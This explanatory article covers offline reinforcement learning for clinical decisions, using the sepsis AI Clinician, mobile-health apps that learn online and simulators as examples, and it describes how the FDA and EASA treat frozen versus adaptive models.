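# Training AI systems on recorded data before deployment, where learning by trial and error is unsafe

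## Learning from records and learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The program tries actions and increasingly chooses those that have led to higher rewards, without being given a list of correct answers. Researchers have used RL to build programs that play games, control robots and drive cars. Mistakes made while learning are harmless in a game but can injure someone on a road or a hospital ward. In such settings, researchers can use offline RL, in which the program learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions and outcomes and tries no new actions during training. Offline pre-training uses this method to prepare a program for live operation, where it may continue learning.

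Health care depends on offline learning more than most fields do. Zhao (2026) explains in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that unsafe experiments on patients are unacceptable, so the data have to come from what clinicians have already done.

### Eighteen decisions in intensive care

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. An intensive-care team treating it must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London turned this into an RL problem with the AI Clinician, a system they presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). The system has 25 possible combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.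 *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the system's advice, reports that it divides each patient's history into four-hour steps. That makes 18 decisions over 72 hours.

Eighteen steps is the maximum, and the average patient's record in the original data had about 14, according to *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). Komorowski and colleagues also concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and call it a compromise between the available data and how fast patients change. Most of the field has kept the four-hour step anyway. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies, 11 of which used it.

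The basic vocabulary of RL fits this example closely.

The *state* is the information the program has when it must make a decision. Sun and Tang use 38 items, of which 33 change over time (such as vital signs and laboratory results) and five do not. The AI Clinician simplifies further by sorting patients into 750 groups with similar readings and treating the group as the state.

The *action* is one of the 25 combinations. Under Sun and Tang's boundaries, the lowest level of either treatment is none, the highest fluid level is at least two litres in four hours, and the highest vasopressor level is at least 0.45 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

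The *reward* is a number that scores what happened. Sun and Tang give 100 points if the patient survives, 0 if not, and nothing for the decisions in between. Komorowski and colleagues based the reward on survival at 90 days rather than on short-term readings such as blood pressure, which responds within minutes. Treatments that improve these readings can leave patients worse off in the long run, and a program rewarded for good readings would learn to improve the readings rather than survival.

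A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The clinicians in the records had one too, though nobody wrote it down and it varied from doctor to doctor. RL researchers call the policy that produced the recorded actions the *behaviour policy*.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state, written $Q(s,a)$, is the estimated total future reward of taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. If the only reward is 100 points for survival, a Q-value of 80 for "moderate fluid, low vasopressor" means an estimated 80% chance that the patient lives if the team gives that combination now and follows the policy afterwards. If "more fluid, no vasopressor" has a Q-value of 70, the policy should choose the first combination. Most systems also apply a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Sun and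 Tang use in training, survival at the end of an 18-decision stay is worth about 84 points at the first decision.

Q-values at neighbouring steps have to agree with each other, and most of the learning methods in this field exploit that fact. If the action $a$ in state $s$ brings a reward $r$ and leads to the state $s'$, then on average

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy takes next. The value of a dose at noon is therefore tied to the value of the patient's condition at four o'clock.

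### Learning by acting

Suppose that, in violation of medical ethics, a program learned to treat sepsis online, by acting on live patients. It would start with arbitrary Q-values. At the first decision it would pick a combination, then observe the patient's new state four hours later. It would then move its estimate for that combination slightly towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimated value in the new state. This is Q-learning, one of the oldest RL algorithms. The program would repeat this step at every decision for every patient, and its policy would change as its estimates did.

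The program also has to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn about them. If it always chose the drug combination that currently looked best, it might never learn that another was better. A common method is to act at random in a small share of decisions. If that share were one in ten, about 85 of every 100 patients would receive at least one randomly chosen combination over 18 decisions each.

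A half-trained program can do harm not only by choosing at random but also by pursuing exactly what its reward measures. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* warns that a learning program that optimizes short-term glucose readings may prescribe too much insulin and cause dangerously low blood sugar. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial that much of the later literature builds on, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) thought that clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with even a fully trained policy, and that using a partially trained one was "out of the question".

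### Learning from records

Offline RL learns from records without trying new actions. Developers divide each past patient's stay into transitions, each consisting of the state, the combination the clinicians gave, the reward, and the state four hours later. The program goes through these transitions many times and adjusts its Q-values in much the same way as before. In the simplest version, which Levine and colleagues describe, an engineer takes ordinary Q-learning, fills its memory with the records, and sets the number of new actions to zero.

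Because the reward comes only at the end, the program has to work backwards from whether each patient survived to estimate the value of earlier decisions. If it recalculates its estimates once per pass through the records, the first pass applies the outcome only to each patient's last decision, and the next pass extends it to the decision before that. An outcome can therefore take up to 18 passes to affect the estimate for the first dose.

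This backward movement also allows a program to improve on the people it learns from. Clinicians might treat one patient well on the first day and badly on the second, and another patient the other way round. If the two patients passed through a similar state in between, the program can combine the good first day with the good second day, though no patient in the records had both. Levine and colleagues give the example of a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and could probably work out how to make one with onions and carrots. Plain imitation, which researchers call behavioural cloning, can't combine records in this way because it copies whatever the clinicians usually did. Komorowski and his co-authors described the treatment decisions in their data as mostly suboptimal, so they wanted a program that could improve on those decisions.

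### Off-policy, offline and frozen

Writers on this subject often run three terms together.

A method is *off-policy* if it can learn from actions chosen by a policy other than the current one, including the program's own earlier versions. Off-policy learning can still involve trial and error. For example, a program that treated patients all day and trained every night on everything it had done would be learning off-policy while still experimenting on patients.

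In *offline* RL, no new data arrive during training. The sepsis program is also off-policy, because clinicians chose the recorded doses, but most off-policy methods were developed with a steady supply of new data and rely on it. Google's *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that such methods can in principle run on a fixed dataset but generally succeed only with live interaction. During live interaction, a program that overestimates a dose's benefit will try the dose, get a poor result and lower its estimate. A program trained only on records can't correct its estimate this way for a dose that nobody gave.

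A *frozen* model's parameters stay the same while it is in use, however it was trained. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to help clinicians read AI studies, combines this property with the separate one of being trained on records. Its glossary defines "off-line models (static models)" as models trained on a fixed retrospective dataset that do not update while caring for patients. That definition fits the septic-shock study the guide discusses, but a hospital could also train a policy on records and then let it keep learning at the bedside.

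A system can also learn by trial and error and then stay fixed after release. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained an insulin-dosing program by trial and error on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, so an overdose could not harm a real person. They then used the trained program in place of a competent clinician to generate records from which other programs could learn offline. If someone froze a program of that kind and installed it in a clinic, it would be a static model that had never been trained offline. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "offline" whether a system will change after release, or from "frozen" whether anyone ran experiments to build it.

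### Why records are harder to learn from than labelled examples

Offline RL resembles supervised learning, the method behind most image and speech recognition, in that both fit a program to a fixed dataset, but the resemblance is misleading.

A program that learns to spot fractures trains on X-rays labelled with the right answer, which stays right whatever the program guesses. A treatment record shows only the dose a patient received and what followed, so the results of the other 24 combinations are missing. Levine and colleagues describe offline RL as, at its core, a matter of answering "what if" questions, because a policy can do better than the clinicians only by doing something they did not do. Patients who received other doses can fill some of the gaps if they were otherwise similar, but often they were not, since doctors give more vasopressor to sicker people. No amount of computation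 will find the best treatment in the records if no clinician ever tried it.

The other difficulty builds up over time. A fracture program's guess has no effect on the next X-ray, whereas a dose changes the patient. Suppose clinicians usually began with plenty of fluid, but the new policy begins with little fluid and a lot of vasopressor. By the second or third decision, its patients are in conditions that few patients in the records reached, so its estimates there rest on very little data. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those met in use is called *distribution shift*. Zhao therefore asks separately whether a policy's predictions in a new setting hold for the new patients, and whether they hold in the states the policy itself brings about.

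A known result about imitation, which Levine and colleagues reproduce, shows how mistakes can add up. Suppose a program copies an ideal doctor and errs in 1% of decisions when the situation resembles those it trained on. If every situation did, it would average 0.18 mistakes per patient over 18 decisions. In the worst case, though, one error takes the patient into unfamiliar territory, and every later decision is wrong as well. An error at the first decision then leads to 18 mistakes in total, an error at the second leads to 17, and so on down to one. These add up to 171, so at a 1% error rate the average could be as high as 1.7 mistakes per patient. In general, the worst case grows with the square of the number of decisions. If the program could enter the new situations and receive correct answers there, the worst case would grow only in proportion to the number of decisions.

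This is a bound, and real patients may well return to familiar conditions after an unusual dose. But the result assumes records full of correct answers, which no sepsis database provides. There is also some experimental evidence that more decisions create more chances for error. Frost and colleagues rewrote sustained insulin doses as separate ten-minute decisions and trained policies on the result. The policies did worse than expected, even in a simulator with similarly short intervals. The researchers suspect that errors compounded, since a single two-hour infusion had become twelve decisions, each of which could be wrong.

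### From batch RL to pre-training

Learning from a fixed set of experience is older than its current name. In 2005 Ernst and colleagues, and separately Riedmiller, published versions of fitted Q-iteration, which fits the Q-values to a whole collection of transitions at once, then recomputes the targets and fits again. Researchers called this batch RL. The term was ambiguous, because "batch" could also describe a program that alternates between collecting data and learning from it. In 2012 Lange and colleagues proposed "pure batch" for learning from a fixed dataset and "growing batch" for alternating between collection and learning.

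These early methods mostly used simple models and small datasets. Deep neural networks made the idea more attractive, because image recognition had improved with millions more pictures and decision-making might improve in the same way with large records of past decisions. Levine and colleagues wrote their 2020 tutorial with that hope, and chose the term "offline reinforcement learning" because "batch" was ambiguous. The tutorial's definition is still sound, though its account of the algorithms is dated.

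Live use has lagged far behind. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device and that they had evaluated it only on past data. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in health care from 2016 to 2026 and found that three had tested a policy prospectively in people, two had used a simulator, and 45 had relied on historical records alone.

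Under the strict definition, the policy goes into use only after training ends, and no further training follows. The term "pre-training" suggests that more training might follow. Levine (2021), in the lecture *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sketched a program that trains for many passes over a large store of past data and "occasionally" gets more. The hospital could handle the sepsis policy in several ways. It could install the policy and never change it. It could collect a year of new records, retrain on the enlarged set away from the ward and install the new version after fresh checks, as in Lange's growing batch. Or it could let the policy update itself from its own live decisions, with or without deliberate exploration, and accept that a policy can get worse when it starts to learn this way. Offline training does not commit the hospital to any of these options, and evidence that the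 starting policy is safe does not show that later versions are safe.

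## Deciding whether a system may experiment in live use

Developers have to work out what kind of experiment a setting can tolerate before they conclude that records are the only option. In medicine, doctors regularly assign treatments at random to critically ill patients, under strict rules. Yet papers on offline RL in medicine often dismiss live experimentation in a sentence. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) calls it "unsafe and infeasible", and *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) says that exploring treatments on patients in this way is "strictly prohibited". Both statements are fair for a program that is free to try any dose, but they are too sweeping as descriptions of medicine.

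### The case against live exploration

If a sepsis program explored on 5% of decisions instead of 10%, most patients would still receive a random dose. The chance of avoiding one over 18 decisions would be $0.95^{18}$, or about 0.40, so about 60% of patients would receive at least one. Even over 14 decisions, the average length of a record in the AI Clinician's data, about half would. Among 1,000 patients with 18 decisions each, the program would give 900 random doses. If it drew evenly from the 25 combinations, 180 of those would be at the highest fluid level, whether or not the patient's heart could handle it.

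The developer could lower the rate further. To give random doses to no more than one patient in twenty, the program would have to explore in only about one decision in 350. A hospital with 500 such patients a year would then give about 26 random doses, roughly one for each combination, to patients in very different conditions. The program would learn almost nothing from so few doses, and they would still put patients at risk.

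Some of the harm would be irreversible. After a dose kills a patient, a program can lower its estimate of that dose's value, but this helps only later patients. Feedback also comes late. The AI Clinician's reward was survival at 90 days, so a program that treated ten patients a week would treat nearly 130 before it learned whether the first had survived.

The first patients would also fare worst, because a program that learns from scratch has learned least when it treats them, and what it learns benefits later patients. Pre-training on records should help, but it doesn't remove the problem. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, found that even near-optimal policies could get sharply worse in simulated tasks once they began learning live. Consent is another problem. Patients who accept treatment are accepting a doctor's judgement about what is best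 for them, not a randomly chosen dose, and many people with sepsis are too ill to agree to a random dose.

### The case for experimenting

Refusing to experiment also causes deaths, which are harder to notice because they happen during ordinary care. Nambiar and colleagues point out that recorded treatment choices reflect shortages of time and resources, limited experience and conflicting trial evidence, and that poor choices can outnumber good ones. If nobody tries a better treatment, every patient gets the worse one. For example, if the better treatment would save two more lives per 100 patients, then in a country with 50,000 such patients a year, each year's delay in discovering it would mean 1,000 more deaths.

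Similar patients may already get different doses simply because different doctors were on duty. Patients bear the risks of this variation, but researchers can learn little from it because doses also depend on how sick patients are. Assigning the same treatments at random could show much more clearly which ones work. This argument for random assignment is hard to rebut where doctors really disagree about what works.

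The COVID-19 pandemic gave considerable support to the case for experimenting in live use. The RECOVERY trial randomly assigned hospital patients to different treatments and found that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths. It was the first treatment shown to do so in a randomised trial (Sirkis, Jones and Bowden, 2022, *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?*). RECOVERY used fixed randomisation, in which a patient's chance of getting each treatment doesn't depend on how earlier patients fared.

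REMAP-CAP, a trial in patients with severe pneumonia, comes closer to RL because it uses *response-adaptive randomisation*. Researchers analyse the results so far and raise the chance that new patients get the treatments that seem to be working. In a simple version, if treatment A has a 70% probability of being better than treatment B, given the data, the next patient has a 70% chance of receiving A.

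According to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*, the REMAP-CAP trial has recruited more than 13,000 patients at over 300 hospitals since 2016 and has reported results from nine domains. A domain is a set of competing treatments, such as different drugs for calming the immune system, from which a patient receives only one. Nearly half of the randomised patients took part in more than one domain, so a single patient can help answer several questions. Doctors keep control over who enters. *Arguing for Adaptive Clinical Trials in Sepsis* explains that a doctor submitting treatment orders in the electronic record can choose to have the patient randomised instead.

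Trials like these limit experimentation in ways that a trial-and-error program does not. Researchers choose a few treatments in advance, all of which doctors consider reasonable for the patients concerned, rather than drawing a new one every four hours. Ethics committees review the plan, and an independent board usually watches for harm as results come in. Participants may still gain nothing. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* describes Precision Promise, a pancreatic cancer trial that attracted only two experimental drugs between 2020 and 2024, neither of which showed a benefit.

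### Apps that learn from their users

In mobile health, researchers have let RL algorithms learn during live use. HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. Five times a day, its algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion suited to the user's situation, and the reward depends on how many steps the user takes in the next 30 minutes.

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a small-scale case of learning first from records and then from live use. In a first trial, 37 sedentary adults spent 42 days using a version of the app that sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 30%. The researchers used those data to set the new algorithm's starting estimates and to build a simulator for testing it. The second version then updated its estimates every night.

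HeartSteps explores by *Thompson sampling*, a method that ties the amount of exploration to the algorithm's uncertainty. In a situation $s$, it sends a suggestion with probability

$$\Pr\{f(s)^\top \beta > \eta\}.$$

Here $f(s)^\top \beta$ is the immediate benefit of a suggestion in a given situation, calculated from the situation's features, $f(s)$, and uncertain weights, $\beta$. The threshold $\eta$ represents the later harm from wearing the user out. When it is unclear whether the benefit exceeds the harm, the probability is near one half, and it moves towards 0 or 1 as evidence builds up. The harm depends on a running tally of recent messages, which shrinks by 5% at each decision and rises by one whenever the app has sent a message. A message's weight in the tally therefore halves in just under three days.

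The app sends no suggestions when its sensors indicate that the user may be driving. The researchers also keep the probability of sending a suggestion away from 0 and 1. *reBandit* (2024) gives the limits for MiWaves, a similar app for reducing cannabis use, as 0.2 and 0.8. These limits guarantee enough randomness for researchers to analyse the data properly afterwards. Even if the algorithm estimates that a prompt is almost certainly useless, it must still send it one time in five, which is four times the exploration rate in the sepsis example. At two decisions a day, this could mean nearly three useless prompts a week, which most people can put up with, though no hospital would accept the same rule for vasopressors.

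Oralytics applies the same approach to toothbrushing. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each person got a toothbrush with sensors, and the algorithm decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send a prompt. This team also started from records, including the data in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) on 32 people who had used an earlier version of the toothbrush for 28 days. The algorithm updated every Sunday and pooled everyone's data, since 140 decisions per person were too few to learn from separately.

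The main risks were modest. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, were concerned that too many prompts would burden participants until they dropped out, and that too few would leave them without help. Staff checked the number of prompts every day, and the software emailed the engineers when something broke. As a fallback, the system made a schedule every morning for the rest of the 70 days, so a phone that lost contact could keep using the last one it had received. If the system couldn't make a schedule, it decided at random, with even odds, whether to send each prompt. If data arrived damaged, the algorithm stored them without learning from them.

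The team needed all three fallbacks. The RL service went down in November 2023 and again in January 2024, which left 23 and then 24 participants relying on saved schedules. A storage error made seven people's data unusable. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), a later analysis of the same trial, leaves out ten participants because synchronisation problems caused messages to arrive outside the 70-day period.

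*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes another failure in MiWaves. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but nobody passed this on to the algorithm, so one participant received the decision meant for another. Engineers fixed the fault within a day. It probably caused nothing worse than a badly timed message, but in a dosing system the same bug could give one patient the vasopressor meant for another.

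It is hard to tell whether these algorithms learned anything, because an algorithm that acts partly at random can produce convincing trends by chance. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed a test for such chance trends using data from 91 HeartSteps users. The test re-runs the algorithm many times on simulated users for whom the apparent pattern does not exist, and counts how often it appears anyway.

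Trella and colleagues applied the test to 16 situations in Oralytics, with 500 re-runs for each. It supported the algorithm's conclusion that evening prompts helped people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also supported the finding that morning prompts were ineffective for engaged people who already brushed well. But a promising trend for poor brushers in the morning was probably due to chance.

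These findings are about what people do shortly after a prompt. Zhao cautions that whether a better short-term response leads to lasting health is a separate question. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since Liao and colleagues report strong evidence from the first HeartSteps trial that suggestions had less effect the longer people stayed in the study.

### Why intensive-care dosing is different

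Zhao argues that a system should need more evidence the more immediate and irreversible its actions are, and that the rapid randomisation used in an app could be unethical for a high-risk treatment. An unwanted message from HeartSteps is briefly annoying, but a badly chosen dose of vasopressor can kill. HeartSteps also receives its reward within half an hour, so a bad policy can show up in days, whereas a sepsis program that waits for 90-day survival could repeat the same mistake for months.

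Whether a system may experiment also depends on people's ability to step in. A HeartSteps user can ignore a suggestion or delete the app, but a sedated patient can't refuse a dose. The patient's safety depends on a doctor noticing the problem in time, possibly at night while looking after several other patients.

Severity alone does not rule out an experiment. Patients in the REMAP-CAP trial are also critically ill, and the trial is acceptable largely because doctors are uncertain which treatment is better, so nobody knowingly gives a patient the worse one. A program that draws at random from 25 combinations can't meet that condition, because for almost any patient, doctors would agree that some of the combinations are wrong.

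### A decision procedure

These differences suggest four questions for developers to ask in order:

1. Which actions would experts already consider wrong in a given situation, and can the developer reliably block them? If not, the system should do no live learning.
2. What could the worst remaining action do before a person noticed and reversed it? If the answer is a nuisance or a small expense, ordinary online learning is reasonable, with monitoring and an off switch.
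3. If the harm could be greater, are experts truly uncertain which of the remaining options is best? If they already know, nothing justifies the risk, and the system should do no live learning.
4. Will results arrive soon enough, and in large enough numbers, to stop a bad option before it harms many people? If so, researchers can run a bounded experiment under a protocol that fixes the options, the randomisation limits, the consent process and the stopping rules in advance. Otherwise, the system should do no live learning.

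Even when the answer is yes, regulators may still say no, since they set their own limits on systems that change after approval.

The sepsis program fails the first question because the developer could block every wrong dose only with a reliable rule for which doses are wrong for which patients, and that is much of what the program is supposed to find out. A narrower experiment could still pass. If doctors disagree about whether to start vasopressors early or give more fluid first, researchers could randomise patients between the two strategies and let doctors depart from them when necessary. The resulting records would also be better for offline training than ordinary ones, because chance rather than the patient's condition would have determined the starting strategy.

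How freely a system may experiment with activity reminders depends on who receives them. Once the developer has blocked messages to drivers, the worst likely result for a healthy adult is irritation, so ordinary online learning is fine. But Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* that the second and third HeartSteps trials enrolled cardiac patients. Urging someone with a heart condition to exercise at the wrong moment could do real harm, so a protocol makes sense for these patients.

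Wang and colleagues give hospital heating as an example. The existing controls probably waste energy but keep people reasonably comfortable, and a learning controller would have to preserve that comfort while it looked for savings. Whether it may experiment can depend on the part of the building. In offices and corridors, a room that is two degrees too cold for an hour is a nuisance. Thermometers show the problem within minutes and an engineer can switch back to the old settings, so the controller could learn online within a fixed temperature range. On wards with frail patients, the hospital would be wise to set a narrower range and follow a formal protocol. In operating theatres and newborn units, it should leave the existing controls alone.

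### Simulators as a third source of experience

Besides records and live trials, a program can learn from simulated patients. It can try anything on them, and its failures waste only computing time. But a simulator has to predict how people respond to an action, which is often what developers know least about.

The simulator that Trella and colleagues built from the Oralytics data, for example, closely matched the trial's averages. Simulated participants did no brushing at 47.3% of decision times, against 47.7% in the trial, and when they did brush, the average was about 131 seconds in both. For individual sessions, though, the simulator was off by 48 seconds on average. The researchers also built it so that a prompt could never directly reduce the brushing that followed, because they considered such an effect nonsensical. An algorithm whose prompts irritated people into skipping that evening's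 brushing would therefore have looked harmless. This simplification is tolerable for toothbrushing, but a sepsis simulator that assumed extra fluid could never hurt would be dangerous.

Behavior can also differ between trials. Xu and colleagues found that HeartSteps participants in Seattle walked most around midday. In a later trial in southern California, which began after the start of the pandemic, walking peaked in the early morning and again in the late afternoon. A simulator built only on the Seattle data would have been wrong about when the Californians walked most.

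To reduce this problem, Xu and colleagues trained a model on activity data from about 1,500 people who had received no prompts, refined it on earlier HeartSteps trials, and then adjusted it using what experts expected of the next group. For the Californian trial, it reproduced patterns over time better than simpler simulators. For the Seattle trials, when the researchers had no earlier data on prompts to give it, it matched the overall distribution of activity only about as well as the simpler ones. They have not yet shown that it helps anyone choose a better algorithm, which they leave to a future trial.

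A simulator is a particularly poor substitute for live experience when developers build it from the same records the policy would learn from. If few patients in those records received an early high dose of vasopressor, the simulated response to that dose is mostly guesswork. A program that searches for the highest reward will tend to choose actions whose benefits the simulator overestimates. Simulators are more useful when they draw on other knowledge. Engineers can use a building's physics to calculate how fast a room cools, and researchers have studied how insulin lowers blood sugar in controlled experiments, but nobody has a comparably reliable model of sepsis. Developers of dosing programs can use simulated patients to find bugs and discard bad designs, but they still depend mainly on records and trials for evidence about which doses work.

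## What regulators allow to change after approval

Regulators approve a product largely on the basis of test results, which apply only to the version tested. Suppose a developer runs a dosing program on 3,000 independent cases and finds no dangerous recommendations. The developer can be 95% confident that the program makes such a recommendation in fewer than about one in 1,000 cases of that kind. If the program changes its own parameters that night, the figure applies only to the old version, but the new version will advise on the next morning's patients. A program that learned every night would go through 365 versions in a year, and testing each one on 3,000 fresh cases would take more than a million cases.

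Freezing the model avoids this problem, regardless of how the model learned. The version in use remains the one regulators approved, and engineers can reproduce a fault after an accident.

None of the main US and European rules on medical devices, aircraft and machinery require AI systems to be trained on recorded data. They mostly concern what may change after approval. Regulators already know how to assess a product that stays the same, so training a system offline and then freezing it is the easiest route to approval. In aviation, it is almost the only route.

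### The FDA and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including much of the software that recommends treatment. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same patient data may produce a different output after an update. The AI devices the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked, and the agency acknowledged that its traditional approach was not designed for adaptive ones.

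This definition of "locked" is slightly narrower than "frozen". The first version of HeartSteps sent suggestions with a fixed probability, so it could respond differently to two identical situations even though its rule never changed. A dosing policy with fixed parameters would also fail the definition if it chose at random between two almost equally good doses.

The FDA also distinguished learning from updating. An algorithm learns when new cases change what it would do, and the update happens when the new version goes into use. A developer can therefore let an algorithm train on incoming records while doctors keep using the old version.

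Under the older rules, a manufacturer had to make a new submission for every update that significantly affected safety or effectiveness. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024, the FDA had approved 1,678 devices of all kinds through premarket approval, its most demanding route, and manufacturers had filed 53,315 supplements for changes to them, or about 32 per device. Approval can take more than a year for some AI devices, so a company that retrained its model every three months could have several versions waiting at once.

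The FDA handles planned changes to approved devices through the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act provides the legal basis for these plans and covers all devices, not just those with AI. The FDA first finalised its advice for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

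FDA staff explained the three parts of a plan in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025):

- The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and the performance the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the criteria a new version must meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

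If a change is in the plan and the new version meets the criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission to the FDA. If the new version doesn't meet them, or the manufacturer used a method other than the one in the plan, the authorisation doesn't cover it. The ordinary rules then apply, and they usually require a new submission. Plans are optional, so a manufacturer can also submit every significant change separately.

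Many manufacturers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device's manufacturer must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later one. Otherwise, planned updates could gradually lower the standard for other companies' products without the FDA having examined the updated device.

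The FDA does not rule out automatic updates. According to Carvalho, the plan should specify whether the manufacturer will make each change automatically, manually or by a mixture of the two, and whether all sites will receive the same version. In principle, a device could retrain, run its tests and install the new version without human intervention. Each new version would still have to pass the authorised tests before installation, unlike the changes made by a program that adjusts its doses after every patient.

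Few manufacturers had used these plans by the end of 2024. Carvalho counts 1,016 authorised AI devices, of which 15 had one.

### What a plan for the sepsis policy might contain

Suppose 20 hospitals, each with 500 sepsis patients a year, use a sepsis policy that recommends doses while doctors make the decisions. The developer wants to retrain it once a year.

The description of modifications could list a single change, retraining on the past year's records. The policy would keep the same patient readings as inputs, the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and the same group of adult intensive-care patients. Adding a new drug, treating children, or letting the software give doses itself would fall outside the plan. Letting it give doses would also raise its risk. In the international scheme that the FDA used in 2019, software that treats patients in critical condition is in the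 highest of four risk categories, and software that guides a clinician's decisions about them is in the second highest.

The protocol would specify which records are good enough to use and require the developer to wait 90 days to learn which patients survived. It would set aside the records of a fifth of the patients for testing and fix the training method in advance. The developer would have to show that a new version was unlikely to lower survival by more than three percentage points, and the new version could never recommend a dose combination on a blocked list. An engineer would install it at all 20 hospitals after telling the staff, and keep the old version ready in case of trouble.

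Sharing one version among the hospitals makes the test much more informative. Testing it on a fifth of the 10,000 patients gives a test group of 2,000. If about 20% of them die, the measured death rate has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. A hospital that trained its own version would have only 100 test patients and a margin of about eight points, so it could easily miss a change that killed three more patients in every 100.

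The protocol should also limit how many times the developer may try again. If the test wrongly passes an unsafe version 5% of the time, a developer who submits 20 unsafe versions to independent tests has a 64% chance of having at least one pass.

In the impact assessment, the developer would have to consider how the policy affects its future training data. If the policy recommends little fluid and doctors usually agree, next year's records will include fewer patients who received a lot. The data used for retraining will then contain less evidence that could reveal a mistake in the original advice.

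The survival criterion is the hardest part of the plan to make credible. Sepsis records, unlike labelled X-rays, can't show directly how a new version would have done. The margins of error above are therefore best cases, because they assume the test patients were treated as the new policy recommends. In practice the developer would have to rely on off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's results from data collected under a different one. The FDA would have to accept that estimate as sufficient evidence for a release. It could instead require a clinical trial for every update, but this would take most of the time the plan was meant to save.

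### Why a frozen policy can still fall outside aviation guidance

Engineers can trace each piece of code in conventional aircraft software to a requirement, but they can't trace the parameters of a trained neural network this way, so the aviation industry needs new ways to show that such a system is safe. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have worked on the problem together since 2019. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own guidance and rules.

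The table shows the status of the main documents in late 2026. The information on the industry standard comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114*. Two sources cover EASA's documents: EASA's paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Learning covered |
|---|---|---|
| ER-022 / AIR6988, the standards bodies' statement of concerns | Published in 2021 | Offline learning |
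| ED-324 / ARP6983, their guidelines for developers | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Offline supervised learning |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024; EASA proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 | Offline supervised and unsupervised learning; Issue 03 adds RL |
| NPA 2025-07, EASA's first proposed AI rules | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had yet to publish its responses in September | Supervised and unsupervised learning |

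Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper covers offline learning in which the model is "frozen" at the time of approval. "Offline" here means that learning has stopped by then. The training data need not be records of past decisions, as it is in offline RL. Issue 2 also excludes reinforcement learning, so a policy trained by offline RL falls outside the guidance even if it is completely frozen.

EASA's definitions don't clearly cover offline RL. EASA describes RL as learning by trial and error in an environment where the program can practise. Offline RL involves no practice, so a developer might argue that the exclusion of RL doesn't apply. But offline RL doesn't fit EASA's description of supervised learning either, because that requires data labelled with the expected output, and a flight record shows what the pilot did, which was not necessarily the best thing to do.

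Behavioural cloning fits the guidance more easily, because it treats the pilot's action as the correct answer. The guidance offers a clearer route for a program that copies pilots, including their mistakes, than for one that uses the same records to try to outperform them. This has some justification, because a tester can check a copying program by comparing its choices with the recorded ones, whereas judging a program that departs from the records requires working out where its choices would have led.

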